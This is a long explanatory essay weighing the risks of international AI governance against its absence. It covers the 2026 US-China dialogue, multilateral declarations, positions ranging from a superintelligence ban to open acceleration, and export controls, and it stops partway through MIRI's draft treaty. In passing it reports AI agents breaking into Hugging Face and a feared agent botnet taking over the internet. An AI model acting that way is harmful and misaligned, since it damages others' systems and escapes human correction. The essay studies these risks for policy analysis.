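# Weighing the dangers of global AI governance against the dangers of its absence

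## What is being weighed, and where do international talks stand?

Global AI governance means rules on artificial intelligence that states agree among themselves, together with any body that monitors or enforces those rules. Such an arrangement is called an international AI regime. It can range from an emergency telephone line between states to a worldwide ban on certain systems.

Governments have to decide how much global AI governance they want. Some people think that companies and states, racing to build more capable AI with no binding rules between them, could cause an irreversible catastrophe. Others think that enforcing such rules worldwide would itself do lasting harm, or that the rules would cost a great deal and fail to restrain the states that matter most. People who believe in both dangers can still disagree about how large each one is, and whether some regime would reduce the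 first without causing too much of the second.

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. Superintelligence (ASI) means AI far more capable than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, and no such system exists yet. The US government, however, uses "super intelligence", or SI, as its name for AI in general, so a US statement about "SI incidents" covers ordinary AI models. President Donald Trump prefers the term because "artificial" makes the intelligence sound fake, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026).

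Alignment is the task of making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers or users intend. Loss of control occurs when people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. A misaligned system is a faulty product, but it becomes a graver worry if its operators cannot switch it off. Alignment does not by itself prevent misuse, because a system that reliably does what its user intends would also help a user who intends to commit a crime.

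### Five degrees of regime

Proposals differ in how much freedom states would give up. Five rough degrees cover most of them:

1. Talks and an incident channel. Governments exchange views and warn each other when something goes wrong, as the United States and China agreed to do in September 2026.
2. Shared testing standards. Countries agree on how to measure what a model can do, so that a test result from one country means the same in another. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies, works on this.
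3. An agency with inspectors. The usual model is the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors visit nuclear sites to check that states are not diverting material to weapons.
4. Caps on training. Training is the computation that produces a model, and states would forbid training runs above an agreed size. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 had this form: the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to hold no underground nuclear test above 150 kilotons.
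5. A ban on superintelligence. The closest precedent is the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, under which states gave up an entire class of weapon.

For AI, only the first two degrees exist in any form, so the other examples come from arms control. The Biological Weapons Convention is a total ban but has no inspectorate, while the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects countries that continue to run reactors. Verification, meaning the methods by which one party checks that another keeps an agreement, can therefore be weaker under a strict rule than under a mild one.

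### The dangers on each side

| When it arises | Danger | How it could come about |
|---|---|---|
| Without a regime | Loss of control | A developer builds a system that people cannot correct or stop |
| Without a regime | Misuse | Criminals or governments turn capable models to cyberattacks or biological weapons |
| Without a regime | A race that cuts safety work | Each developer skips tests for fear that a rival will not wait |
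| Without a regime | War | A state attacks to stop a rival's lead, or mistakes an AI accident for an attack |
| With a regime | Oppressive enforcement | Authorities gain powers to watch computing and use them against opponents |
| With a regime | Lost benefits | Medical and economic advances come late or never |
| With a regime | Covert programmes | Honest states stop while others carry on in secret and overtake them |
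| With a regime | False security | Governments trust an agreement that does not work and drop other precautions |
| With a regime | Permanent prohibition | A halt that began as temporary never ends |

A regime would at best reduce the first four dangers, because accidents and crimes can happen under any treaty. Most of the other five grow as the rules get stricter. For example, a telephone line between governments can't be used to oppress a population, and governments have no need for covert programmes if nothing is forbidden. False security is the exception, because even an incident channel could mislead the governments relying on it if no one answers.

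Any proposal has to be compared with what would probably happen without it. This baseline includes the rules and rivalries that already exist. As of December 2026, it includes a good deal of diplomacy, nearly all of it at the two lightest degrees.

### The United States and China

The United States and China already had one understanding about AI when they began their 2026 talks. In Lima in November 2024, President Joe Biden and China's president, Xi Jinping, agreed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. China had never said so before, according to the public radio report *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (KIOS, 2024).

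Trump ruled out anything broader before Xi reached Washington in September 2026. He wrote that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is" and that "Our guardrail is the DOJ!" (the US Department of Justice). At the White House, Xi called for AI to stay "always under human control". The Los Angeles Times reported both remarks in *Xi, in lavish Trump summit, urges ‘human control’ over AI* (2026).

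The White House published the results late on 25 September. The Korea Times reported that the two countries set up a US-China Super Intelligence Dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits", with the next exchange due by November, and agreed to establish a communication channel for incidents. The announced terms oblige both sides to talk, but not to test or limit any model or disclose anything about one. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that the White House did not explain which incidents would justify using the channel or what notice each side would have to give the other.

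The two governments also described the purpose differently. China's foreign ministry said the two sides should step up exchanges and work toward consensus as the technology advances, according to CNA's *China, US agree to AI dialogue, tariff cuts on $30 billion*. Trump told reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". He put the American lead at a year or more and said he was "not looking to open it up" to China, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

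Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told the US broadcaster VOA that for the channel to work, each government would first have to make its own AI companies report serious incidents at home. The two governments would then have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other and assign technical staff to the job. He thought a likely trigger would be an AI agent breaking into computer systems in either country, as agents built on OpenAI models did to the software platform Hugging Face in July. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the threshold to be higher, requiring serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. The channel would provide early warnings under Triolo's threshold but mostly report disasters under Chan's.

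Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, doubted that the US-China relationship could support much more than this. He argued that China is close enough behind the United States to believe it can catch up, which complicates any talk of cooperation. He still thought dialogue could help both governments understand the risks and build some confidence in each other.

In a speech on 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the talks for the United States, said he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). That would move the dialogue towards the second degree, shared testing standards, although exchanging methods falls well short of adopting common ones. Trump's tone had also softened. The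 Indian Express' *US President Donald Trump says AI risks can be managed* reported that he told CBS he did not mind guardrails so long as they did not put the United States in "a deep second position" behind China.

Trump and Xi met again for an hour on 19 November in Shenzhen, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. The public accounts of what they agreed about AI do not match:

- Bessent told CNBC the next day that both leaders wanted humans involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and did not want AI to be autonomous in "major military actions". The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* carried his remarks.
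- China's state news agency, Xinhua, reported only that Xi had urged the two countries to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control, in the wording that Rediff (2026) printed beside Bessent's.
- Trump told NBC that he and Xi thought guardrails a good thing, at least on a minimal basis. Asked what "minimal" meant, he replied that they had not gone into definitions. HuffPost Greece's *Τραμπ* carried the exchange and credited Reuters.

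The military understanding therefore rests publicly on the American account. The Chinese foreign ministry mentioned no specific limits on military systems, as the Czech outlet Volný's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* noted. Bessent's wording is also ambiguous. "Any military decisions" would cover an algorithm that picks out targets in drone footage, while "major military actions" might not. Volný asked whether a commander could approve a whole operation once or would have to confirm every strike, and no official has answered. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. If the understanding holds, it covers more than the Lima statement on nuclear weapons did, but less precisely.

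The incident channel seems to have made little progress in the same two months. In September the White House said there was an agreement to establish it. By the Shenzhen meeting, the two sides had agreed "in principle to explore" a notification mechanism whose scope and operation remained unclear, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told the newspaper that a key measure of success would be whether the leaders' agreements became working arrangements. The rivalry continued during the talks, and three days before the meeting Washington tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced AI chips.

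### The Call for Control and the Paris Call

Other governments have asked for more than the two leading powers have offered. On 21 September, President Alexander Stubb of Finland and Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre of Norway launched a joint statement, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). Twenty-two leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission signed it at the launch, and it remained open for others to sign.

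The signatories want companies to adopt transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before deployment and enough access for independent evaluators to assess the risks. They want governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. Their boldest request is for United Nations members to "explore creating" an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI crosses certain capability thresholds. Such an institution could grow into the third degree of regime, though the signatories do not mention inspectors.

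Nothing in the Call is binding. It creates no agency and sets no thresholds, and the United States, China, Britain and France were not on the original list, as Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) reported. The leaders also did not ask anyone to slow down, as The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* noted at the time.

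Within days, Trump replied at the UN General Assembly that the United States would reject any globalist plan to control AI, and his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, argued against new structures of global governance. Reporter.gr's *Το «Group Chat» των ισχυρών του κόσμου για να μπουν κανόνες*, a Greek article drawing on the Wall Street Journal, reports that many analysts expect little from a global standards body without American and Chinese support. The countries pressing hardest for such a body are mostly consumers of AI, and the leading companies are based elsewhere. Some of those companies still want international rules. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI developer Anthropic, proposed to the UN Security Council an international ban on using AI to develop biological weapons.

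On 9 November France convened a second declaration, this time between governments and companies. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six states and ten companies as signatories, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral AI. Neither the American nor the Chinese government signed. The signatories committed to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and agreed to publish non-sensitive findings in a standard format. They also promised "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities establish or recognise. How much this promise binds a company depends on what its national authorities require.

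Even the official texts differ. The French presidency's version, *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (Élysée, 2026), lists verification among the areas that need urgent results, but the Canadian version omits the word. Companies also promised shutdown mechanisms, but the French safety group CeSIA objected that the declaration lacks teeth, according to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026).

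### The UN panel, the Geneva summit and the G20

Early in 2026, the UN General Assembly confirmed the 40 members of the UN's scientific panel on AI. UN Secretary-General António Guterres said the panel would work towards "science-led governance", according to Free Malaysia Today's *Global summit calls for secure, trustworthy, robust AI* (2026). The panel assesses evidence but cannot inspect a laboratory or forbid a training run, so its influence will depend on whether governments with those powers accept its findings.

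Guterres spoke at the AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026, the fourth in a yearly series. Switzerland's president has announced that Geneva will host the next one in 2027 (Swissinfo, *Dozens of countries call for ‘safe, reliable and robust AI’*). It may end like the Delhi summit, where 86 countries, including the United States and China, signed a closing statement with no concrete commitments. Kratsios had said there a day earlier, "We totally reject global governance of AI", and his government could sign without contradicting him. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, dismissed the text as generic voluntary promises. The computer scientist Stuart Russell called the commitments "not completely inconsequential" and hoped that countries would build binding ones on them.

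Members of the Group of 20 large economies, by contrast, endorsed the non-binding, American-written Carolina Principles shortly before Xi's September visit. Eastland's *US secures G20 support for light-touch rules on AI, emerging tech* describes the principles, which favour separate rules for each sector and discourage new regulatory bodies for AI. Under them, governments should also consider what is lost by delaying useful products. The US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, said that every G20 nation agreed. If so, Australia, Canada, Germany and Türkiye endorsed advice against new AI regulators and soon afterwards signed a call to explore a new international institution. Countries can formally support both because neither is binding.

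G20 leaders are due to consider formally adopting the principles at their summit at Trump's golf resort near Miami. Martí Noticias' *Estados Unidos excluye a Sudáfrica del G20 y redefine prioridades globales* gave the summit dates as 14 and 15 December. The G20's foreign ministers could not agree on a joint text in October, mainly because of the wars that divide them, according to *G20 Heads to Miami Without a Consensus*, an article from The Rio Times' automated newsroom. Trump and Xi also expect to meet in Miami, for the fourth time in the year.

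## Who holds which position, from a ban to full speed?

In this debate, how fast someone wants AI to advance matters less than two separate judgements: how dangerous they think AI is without an agreement, and how dangerous they think the agreement itself would be. Commentators often place people on a single line from "pause" to "accelerate", which shows the speed each person favours but not why.

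Suppose Ana and Ben both oppose a treaty. Ana thinks AI is no more dangerous than other industrial technology, so a treaty would address a problem that hardly exists. Ben thinks AI could kill millions of people, but that any institution strong enough to prevent this would become a tyranny. They are close together on the single line from a ban to full speed, but they oppose the treaty for different reasons. Proof that AI systems were escaping human control would weaken Ana's view but might not affect Ben's. Ben, unlike Ana, would care about a way to check compliance without spying on anyone.

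People also disagree about whether an agreement would work. Let D be the harm a person expects from AI without an agreement, r the share of that harm the agreement would prevent, and H the harm the agreement would cause. The person should support the agreement if r × D is greater than H. Two people who agree on D and H can therefore take opposite positions because they disagree on r. Suppose both put D at 20 and H at 3 (invented numbers, in any unit). One expects the agreement to prevent half the harm and supports it, because 10 is more than 3. The other expects widespread cheating, so that the agreement prevents only a tenth of the harm, and opposes it, because 2 is less than 3.

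H depends on which agreement is proposed. An adviser on US chip export controls argued in *Draconian measures can increase the risk* that some export controls and customer checks are justifiable, but that the risks grow as the controls become more severe. Someone can therefore consistently welcome a hotline while fearing a ban.

Placing positions on a single line from a ban to full speed also mixes up how fast AI should be developed with how international its governance should be. For example, a government can slow its own companies without a treaty, and states can agree on common tests without slowing development.

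### Prohibition

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies, published a statement in October 2025 calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. The ban would have no fixed end date, and the signatories would lift it only once there was both broad scientific consensus that the work could be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. The statement does not specify who would judge whether these conditions had been met or who would enforce the ban. More than 800 prominent figures signed, including the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, and *AISN 65 Measuring Automation and Superintelligence*, a newsletter issue on the statement, put the total number of signatories at over 50,000.

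In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (23 September 2026), Andrea Miotti, who founded the campaign group ControlAI, urges governments to act without waiting for another warning shot. His reasons, given in *The AI Ban We Need* (2025), are that no one knows how to control AI vastly more competent than any human, and that many experts expected superintelligence within five years. His colleague Amadori added in *Alex Amadori's Shortform* that states must restrict development worldwide, not just deployment. That follows if the system itself is the threat, because it could do damage before its developer deployed it.

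Supporters of a ban also need to believe that states would agree to one. Des Browne, a former British defence secretary, argued in RUSI's *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late* (2026) that no state has an interest in anyone building a technology that nobody can control. He wants Britain to prohibit superintelligence at home and then gather a coalition for a global ban.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in California, is the most pessimistic about the baseline. Two of its leaders, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, titled their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. MIRI researchers have since drafted an international agreement to delay superintelligence until people can build it safely. They concede that verification could leak sensitive information and that industry and financial markets would bear costs, so H is above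 zero even here. They accept these drawbacks because they consider a race more dangerous.

Signatories of the 2025 statement supported it for different reasons, as shown by their comments in the Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*. Johnnie Moore, an American evangelical leader, wanted rapid development of AI tools that help cure diseases, but not of autonomous machines that nobody can control, which he called immoral and unnecessary. Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, thought the pursuit of superintelligence threatened "the very foundations of our common humanity". A reliable method of control might resolve Moore's worry about safety, though not necessarily his other objections, and it would not obviously satisfy Robinson.

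Dean Ball of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, asked how anyone could prove superintelligence safe without first building it. He concluded that a ban would require an official institution to build it, under governments that already control armies and police. According to the Marketing AI Institute, he called this "the worst possible way to build superintelligence". Ball thus thinks a ban would create the concentration of power that many of its supporters fear from AI companies.

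Some of the Future of Life Institute's more recent demands don't depend on a treaty. After the UN meetings of September 2026, its president, Anthony Aguirre, asked every country to license AI systems before development and again before release, and to make executives criminally liable for significant harm. His *Statement* (Aguirre, 2026) also called for a halt to the most dangerous capabilities, especially recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its own more capable successors. It asked countries to exclude companies that fail basic safety requirements from their markets. A country with a large market could use this measure to influence foreign developers without their governments' consent.

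### Coordinated pacing

Some people want to slow AI development without banning any eventual form of AI. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, wants to delay superintelligence until 2040. Its researchers think that people cannot prevent superintelligence but can slow it down enough to prepare, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

In July, 1,386 employees of the leading AI companies signed a more modest request, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to pace automated AI development deliberately. Its main reasons are that companies believe they may be close to automating AI research, which could speed up progress beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the results, and that competition keeps each company and country from slowing down alone. One signatory added that pacing works only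 if it is international, and that "a bad implementation can make things worse".

The employees asked for a way to slow AI development, and left open when anyone should use it. They did not call for a stop or a pause, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* noted. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, thought this explained why support was so broad. Someone unsure whether AI needs slowing can still want the option, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, observed that nobody had to endorse a particular view of the risks to sign. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter.

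Anthropic's Dario Amodei went further in September, when he argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that companies must improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. He had changed his mind because AI had begun to contribute substantially to building the next generation of AI, and because agents built on OpenAI models had broken into Hugging Face in July. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable but no better aligned swarm of agents could take over the internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

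His plan has three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators continuing access similar to an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this step without waiting for others.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law stands in the way.
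3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while taking the difficulty of verification seriously.

Only the last step needs an international regime that includes China. Amodei wrote that pacing does not mean halting training, and that spending even an extra year or two on alignment could greatly reduce the risk. He had seen little point in the pause campaigners proposed in 2023, because researchers could not have learned much about aligning capable models from the weak ones available then. His case for slowing down now therefore depends on the belief that today's models are worth studying.

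Amodei also sees danger in the wrong agreement. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he insisted that a slowdown must not let Beijing overtake the United States and its allies, and he backed restrictions on selling advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons were that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that AI has great benefits, and that he believes people can build it safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

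We can't tell from these reasons what he would think of a pause that China verifiably joined. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz asked him to say whether he would want an indefinite pause that included all relevant parties. If he would, his objection is mostly about r, the chance that a pause works. Otherwise, he also thinks the downsides of a successful pause would be too great.

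Amodei and Aguirre disagree on much and would be far apart on a line from "pause" to "accelerate". But Amodei's November essay outlined a law with speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, the capability Aguirre most wants to halt, so they are close on what may be the most consequential single rule.

### An agency for everyone, or a hotline for two

The middle powers (states with some influence but no leading AI industry) have moved towards a multilateral agency. In September the Finnish and Norwegian leaders' Call for Control asked UN members to explore creating one. According to Aguirre, the UN's scientific panel warned that current safeguards were "unravelling" on the day the Call was launched, and António Guterres called for "responsible pacing" a day later.

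Their position assumes that AI's dangers cross borders, that a patchwork of national safeguards will not contain them, and that an agency would give these states a voice. In July 2025, Premier Li Qiang put forward China's own proposal, a world AI cooperation organisation that might be based in Shanghai. Supporters of an agency may therefore still disagree about who should lead it.

Scott Bessent's approach needs much less trust. It consists of an incident channel and the exchange of testing methods that he predicted on 10 November. This minimal risk management makes sense to anyone who believes that rivals share an interest in avoiding accidents but that neither will accept limits the other could exploit. An exchange of methods does little harm if it fails, provided that neither government mistakes it for protection.

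### National primacy

The White House rejects global rules, though it accepts some talks with China. After Amodei's September essay, President Trump refused to slow AI development, saying China would catch up. "Whoever wins AI, wins", he told reporters, according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’*. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, his administration had already described a race for global dominance and promised to counter Chinese influence in international governance bodies.

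The plan also directed US agencies to evaluate frontier models for national security risks. The administration treated AI's dangers as a job for American institutions, and considered losing the American lead a greater danger than most of them. On this view, an agreement that slowed the United States would itself bring about the worst outcome. Amodei shares part of that fear. He wrote that a Chinese lead would pose "grave danger", but he thinks the American lead leaves room for precautions.

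### AI as an ordinary technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton University, reject the view of AI that most of these proposals assume. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) compares AI with electricity and the internet, both of which transformed whole economies. Narayanan and Kapoor call AI "normal" because they think people can remain in control of it and its effects will unfold over decades, not because they consider it unimportant.

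They distinguish three processes that move at different speeds. Researchers invent new methods, companies turn them into products, and people and organisations then change how they work to use those products. The last process is slow, particularly where mistakes are dangerous, because hospitals and other institutions have to learn what they can rely on. A rapid rise in test scores does not by itself refute this view, because the claim is about how capabilities come to have effects. Evidence that AI systems could cause great harm before institutions adopted them would weaken it more.

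Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to reduce uncertainty about AI's effects and to build resilience, the capacity to withstand and recover from failures. For example, email filters can stop fraudulent messages no matter which model wrote them. Narayanan and Kapoor oppose rules that would confine powerful AI to a few approved developers, arguing that such rules would be hard to enforce, concentrate power, and create single points of failure. They regard a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI as speculative, so they see little benefit to justify those harms.

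### Markets and the knowledge problem

Libertarian opponents of global rules doubt that a central body could ever know enough to govern AI well. Their argument comes from the Austrian school of economics. Ludwig von Mises argued in 1920 that planners without market prices cannot rationally compare uses of scarce resources. Friedrich Hayek added in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) that the knowledge an economy needs is scattered among countless people, and that much of it is local and soon out of date, so no committee can collect it. Prices let people act on what others know without anyone having to collect it all.

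After the UN debates of September 2026, libertarian critics again argued that nobody knows beforehand which uses of AI will prove valuable or which designs will fail, and that people find out by trying. In their view, when many companies experiment, most mistakes are small and competitors learn from them. A world agency would replace those experiments with one decision, and its mistakes would apply everywhere at once. People might never discover those mistakes, because no rival would be operating under different rules.

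A defender of international rules can reply that a ban on one class of system, unlike a production plan, leaves every other decision to the market and requires the regulator to know only that the banned class is too dangerous. In *The Road to Serfdom* (1944), Hayek himself considered bans on certain poisonous substances compatible with competition, and he recognised that prices do not capture harms such as factory smoke, which fall on people outside the transaction. Trial and error also works only if people can still learn from the error, which they can after a company goes bankrupt but might not be able to after an irreversible loss of control.

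The reply does not fully solve the problem, because someone still has to decide which models belong to the forbidden class. A limit on computing power might catch harmless models and miss dangerous ones that use less. The knowledge argument is therefore strongest against an agency that licenses each model on its merits. It is weaker against a simple ban on an agreed class, and it barely applies to an incident channel.

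Peter Thiel, the investor who co-founded PayPal and Palantir, worries more that a central body would have too much power than that it would know too little. In a June 2025 interview with the *New York Times*, he warned that fear of catastrophe could lead people to accept world government.

### Open acceleration

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen wants developers to build AI as fast as they can. In *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), he argued that governments should let open-source AI spread freely, so that a few large companies cannot use regulation to shut out competitors. He dismissed the idea that AI will decide to kill people, because in his view a machine has no goals of its own. A few months later, in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, he wrote that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives", since AI could prevent deaths from disease and accidents.

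Andreessen also wants the United States to beat China, so he largely shares the White House's goal. But releasing a model openly can work against that goal, because Chinese companies can also download its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. No later agreement could reliably recall the copies, so open acceleration is harder to reverse than building quickly and keeping the weights private.

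### When estimates and policies come apart

Hinton signed the call for prohibition. He has put the chance that advanced AI ends humanity within 30 years at 10 to 20 per cent, according to The Business Times' *If AI has a one-in-five chance of destroying us*. Elon Musk, who founded the AI company xAI, said in March 2024 that he probably agreed with Hinton that the figure was about 10 or 20 per cent. But Musk thought the likely good outweighed the bad, and he kept building frontier models. He has since endorsed Amodei's call for pacing, which falls well short of a ban.

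The philosopher Nick Bostrom and the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström both take the risk of extinction seriously. In Bostrom's 2026 model of when to launch superintelligence, an early launch is nevertheless mostly the better choice, because the model includes what people alive today could gain from much longer lives. In *Full speed ahead!* (2026), Häggström objected that Bostrom had left out future generations and said nothing about consent. He wants a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anyone takes such a gamble. The two men disagree about whose interests count and who may decide, so a more exact estimate of the risk would not settle their dispute.

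Trump and the Chinese government, by contrast, both dismissed the slowdown that American AI executives called for in September, but for opposite reasons. Trump said it would let China catch up. Beijing called the warnings "fearmongering" from a "Cold War playbook", TechRadar reported, and Amodei's support for chip controls gave it grounds to suspect that the slowdown was a plan to keep China behind. They can hardly both be right about who would gain. A plan that reassured one government by protecting its position could easily confirm the other's suspicion.

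The ratings below are inferences from public statements, and the "agreement" is a binding one that limits development.

| Position | Danger without an agreement | Danger from the agreement | Belief that carries most weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibition (Miotti, MIRI) | Very high | Real, but smaller | Nobody knows how to control superintelligence |
| Coordinated pacing (Amodei) | High | High if China takes the lead | Extra time spent on alignment makes AI much safer |
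| Multilateral agency (Finland, Norway) | High | Low if the agency is well designed | Separate national safeguards will not hold |
| Minimal US-China risk management (Bessent) | Moderate | Rises with the strictness of the rules | Rivals will exchange warnings but not accept limits |
| National primacy (Trump) | Moderate, and manageable at home | Very high | The country that leads in AI gains a decisive advantage |
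| Ordinary technology (Narayanan and Kapoor) | Low to moderate | High | Adoption is slow enough for societies to adapt |
| Market and libertarian opposition (Thiel) | Varies from low to high | Very high | No central body can know enough, or be trusted with the power |
| Open acceleration (Andreessen) | Low | Very high | AI has no goals of its own, and delay costs lives |

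## Which alternatives should be compared?

Comparing an arrangement that could exist with one that could not doesn't help a government decide. For example, a treaty that every state obeyed would be safer than an arms race, and national laws that always worked would be better than a treaty that many states violated.

In *Information and Efficiency* (1969), the economist Harold Demsetz called this way of arguing the "nirvana approach". He was criticizing Kenneth Arrow, who had shown why a free market might produce too little innovation. According to Econlib's *Biography of Harold Demsetz*, Arrow then assumed that government intervention would bring the economy closer to the ideal. Demsetz granted that ideal intervention might do so, but pointed out that Arrow had not shown that actual intervention would. He wanted economists to compare real institutions with each other. Farmer Hayek's *Demsetz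 on Comparative Institutions* (2015) reproduces a passage in which he accepts using an ideal as a yardstick if every real option is measured against it.

Demsetz named three fallacies that the nirvana approach encourages, and the Fraser Institute's *The Nirvana Approach* (2023) quotes his list. The "grass is always greener" fallacy is to conclude that an alternative must be better because the present arrangement is flawed. The "free lunch" fallacy is to forget that the alternative has drawbacks. The "people could be different" fallacy is to expect a new institution to rid people of the motives that caused trouble under the old one. Supporters of a treaty commit this third fallacy if they expect governments that now race for advantage to become honest inspectors once they sign. Opponents commit it if they think officials would abuse an international agency's powers but use the same powers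 well at home.

Each side's error distorts the comparison between r × D, the harm an agreement prevents, and H, the harm it causes. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a realistic estimate puts D at 20, r at 0.3 and H at 4. The agreement then prevents slightly more harm (6) than it causes (4). Someone who imagines a perfect treaty raises r to 0.9 and lowers H to 1, so the agreement appears to prevent 18 times as much harm as it causes. Someone who imagines responsible competitors or flawless national regulators lowers D to 5, so the agreement appears to cause more harm (4) than it prevents (1.5).

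The theory of the second best is a reason to be careful about approaching an ideal one piece at a time. Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster showed in 1956 that if an economy cannot meet one of the conditions for the best outcome, meeting more of the others can make things worse. For example, a monopoly that pollutes a river usually produces less than competing firms would. Breaking it up could lower prices but put more waste in the river.

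It might be safest for every AI developer to slow down, but if only the careful ones do, the reckless ones may take the lead. Relying on competition has a similar problem. Competition normally punishes companies for bad products, but no company could pay for a global catastrophe, so more competitors could mean more risk. Partial measures can still help, but we can't assume they do just because they resemble part of an ideal solution.

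### The restrictions that already exist

The baseline already includes many restrictions on AI. The United States, for instance, controls who may buy advanced AI chips. Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) explains that before November 2026, exporters needed a licence to send these chips to about 40 countries, or to any company headquartered in China, wherever it operated. Chinese companies could still rent computing power from data centres in other countries.

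A rule that took effect on 19 November restricts this remote access. Exporters now need a licence if they know that a data centre anywhere in the world will give companies based in China or certain other countries more than a set amount of computing power. They must also keep records of how the data centre checks who owns its customers. Chips already in place can also need new authorisation if the centre starts serving restricted companies, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The rule extends licensing for direct sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, and Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates. The rule removes a Biden-era control on exporting model weights, which the Trump administration had never intended to enforce.

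Opponents of a treaty therefore can't count all monitoring of computing as a harm of the treaty. The US government already requires some monitoring worldwide, without having negotiated it with other governments. Opponents also can't assume that these controls work well. The new rule followed reports that the Commerce Department had ignored smuggling, according to *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026). MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), estimated that smugglers had probably already brought between 100,000 and 1 million Nvidia H100 AI chips into China.

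Domestic laws are also part of the baseline. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. It presumes that a model is in this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP), which are basic arithmetic steps. California requires large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents, and New York has passed a similar law. But the AI Act exempts systems that states use only for military purposes, so it may not cover the project that most worries a rival government.

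A world without a treaty is not one of open science, because governments can suppress research too. Under the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, information about nuclear weapons is secret as soon as anyone produces it, even in a private laboratory, though American courts have never settled whether this rule is constitutional. The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets US agencies forbid inventors from disclosing or even using their own inventions. Scher and colleagues cite both laws as precedents for restricting AI research.

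Finally, rival states may restrain each other by threatening sabotage. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the AI entrepreneur Alexandr Wang argued that a state trying to gain sole control of superintelligence should expect its rivals to sabotage the attempt. They could begin with covert cyberattacks and go as far as bombing data centres. The paper called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction and argued that it already described the position of the leading AI powers.

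States have sabotaged programmes they feared. The United States and Israel reportedly used the Stuxnet cyberweapon against Iran's uranium centrifuges in 2010, and both bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. But Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, so we can infer little from these attacks about what the United States and China would dare to do to each other. Deterrence also requires each side to recognise when the other's project has become dangerous. Without an agreed threshold, a government might attack a harmless project or wait too long to stop a dangerous one.

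### MIRI's draft agreement

MIRI's draft is detailed enough to compare with this baseline. It would put the United States and China in charge of a coalition that other states could join, and divide the training of AI models into three bands:

- Above 10²⁴ FLOP, states would ban training altogether.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run, and developers could use only methods on an approved list.
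- Below 10²² FLOP, developers would need no permission.

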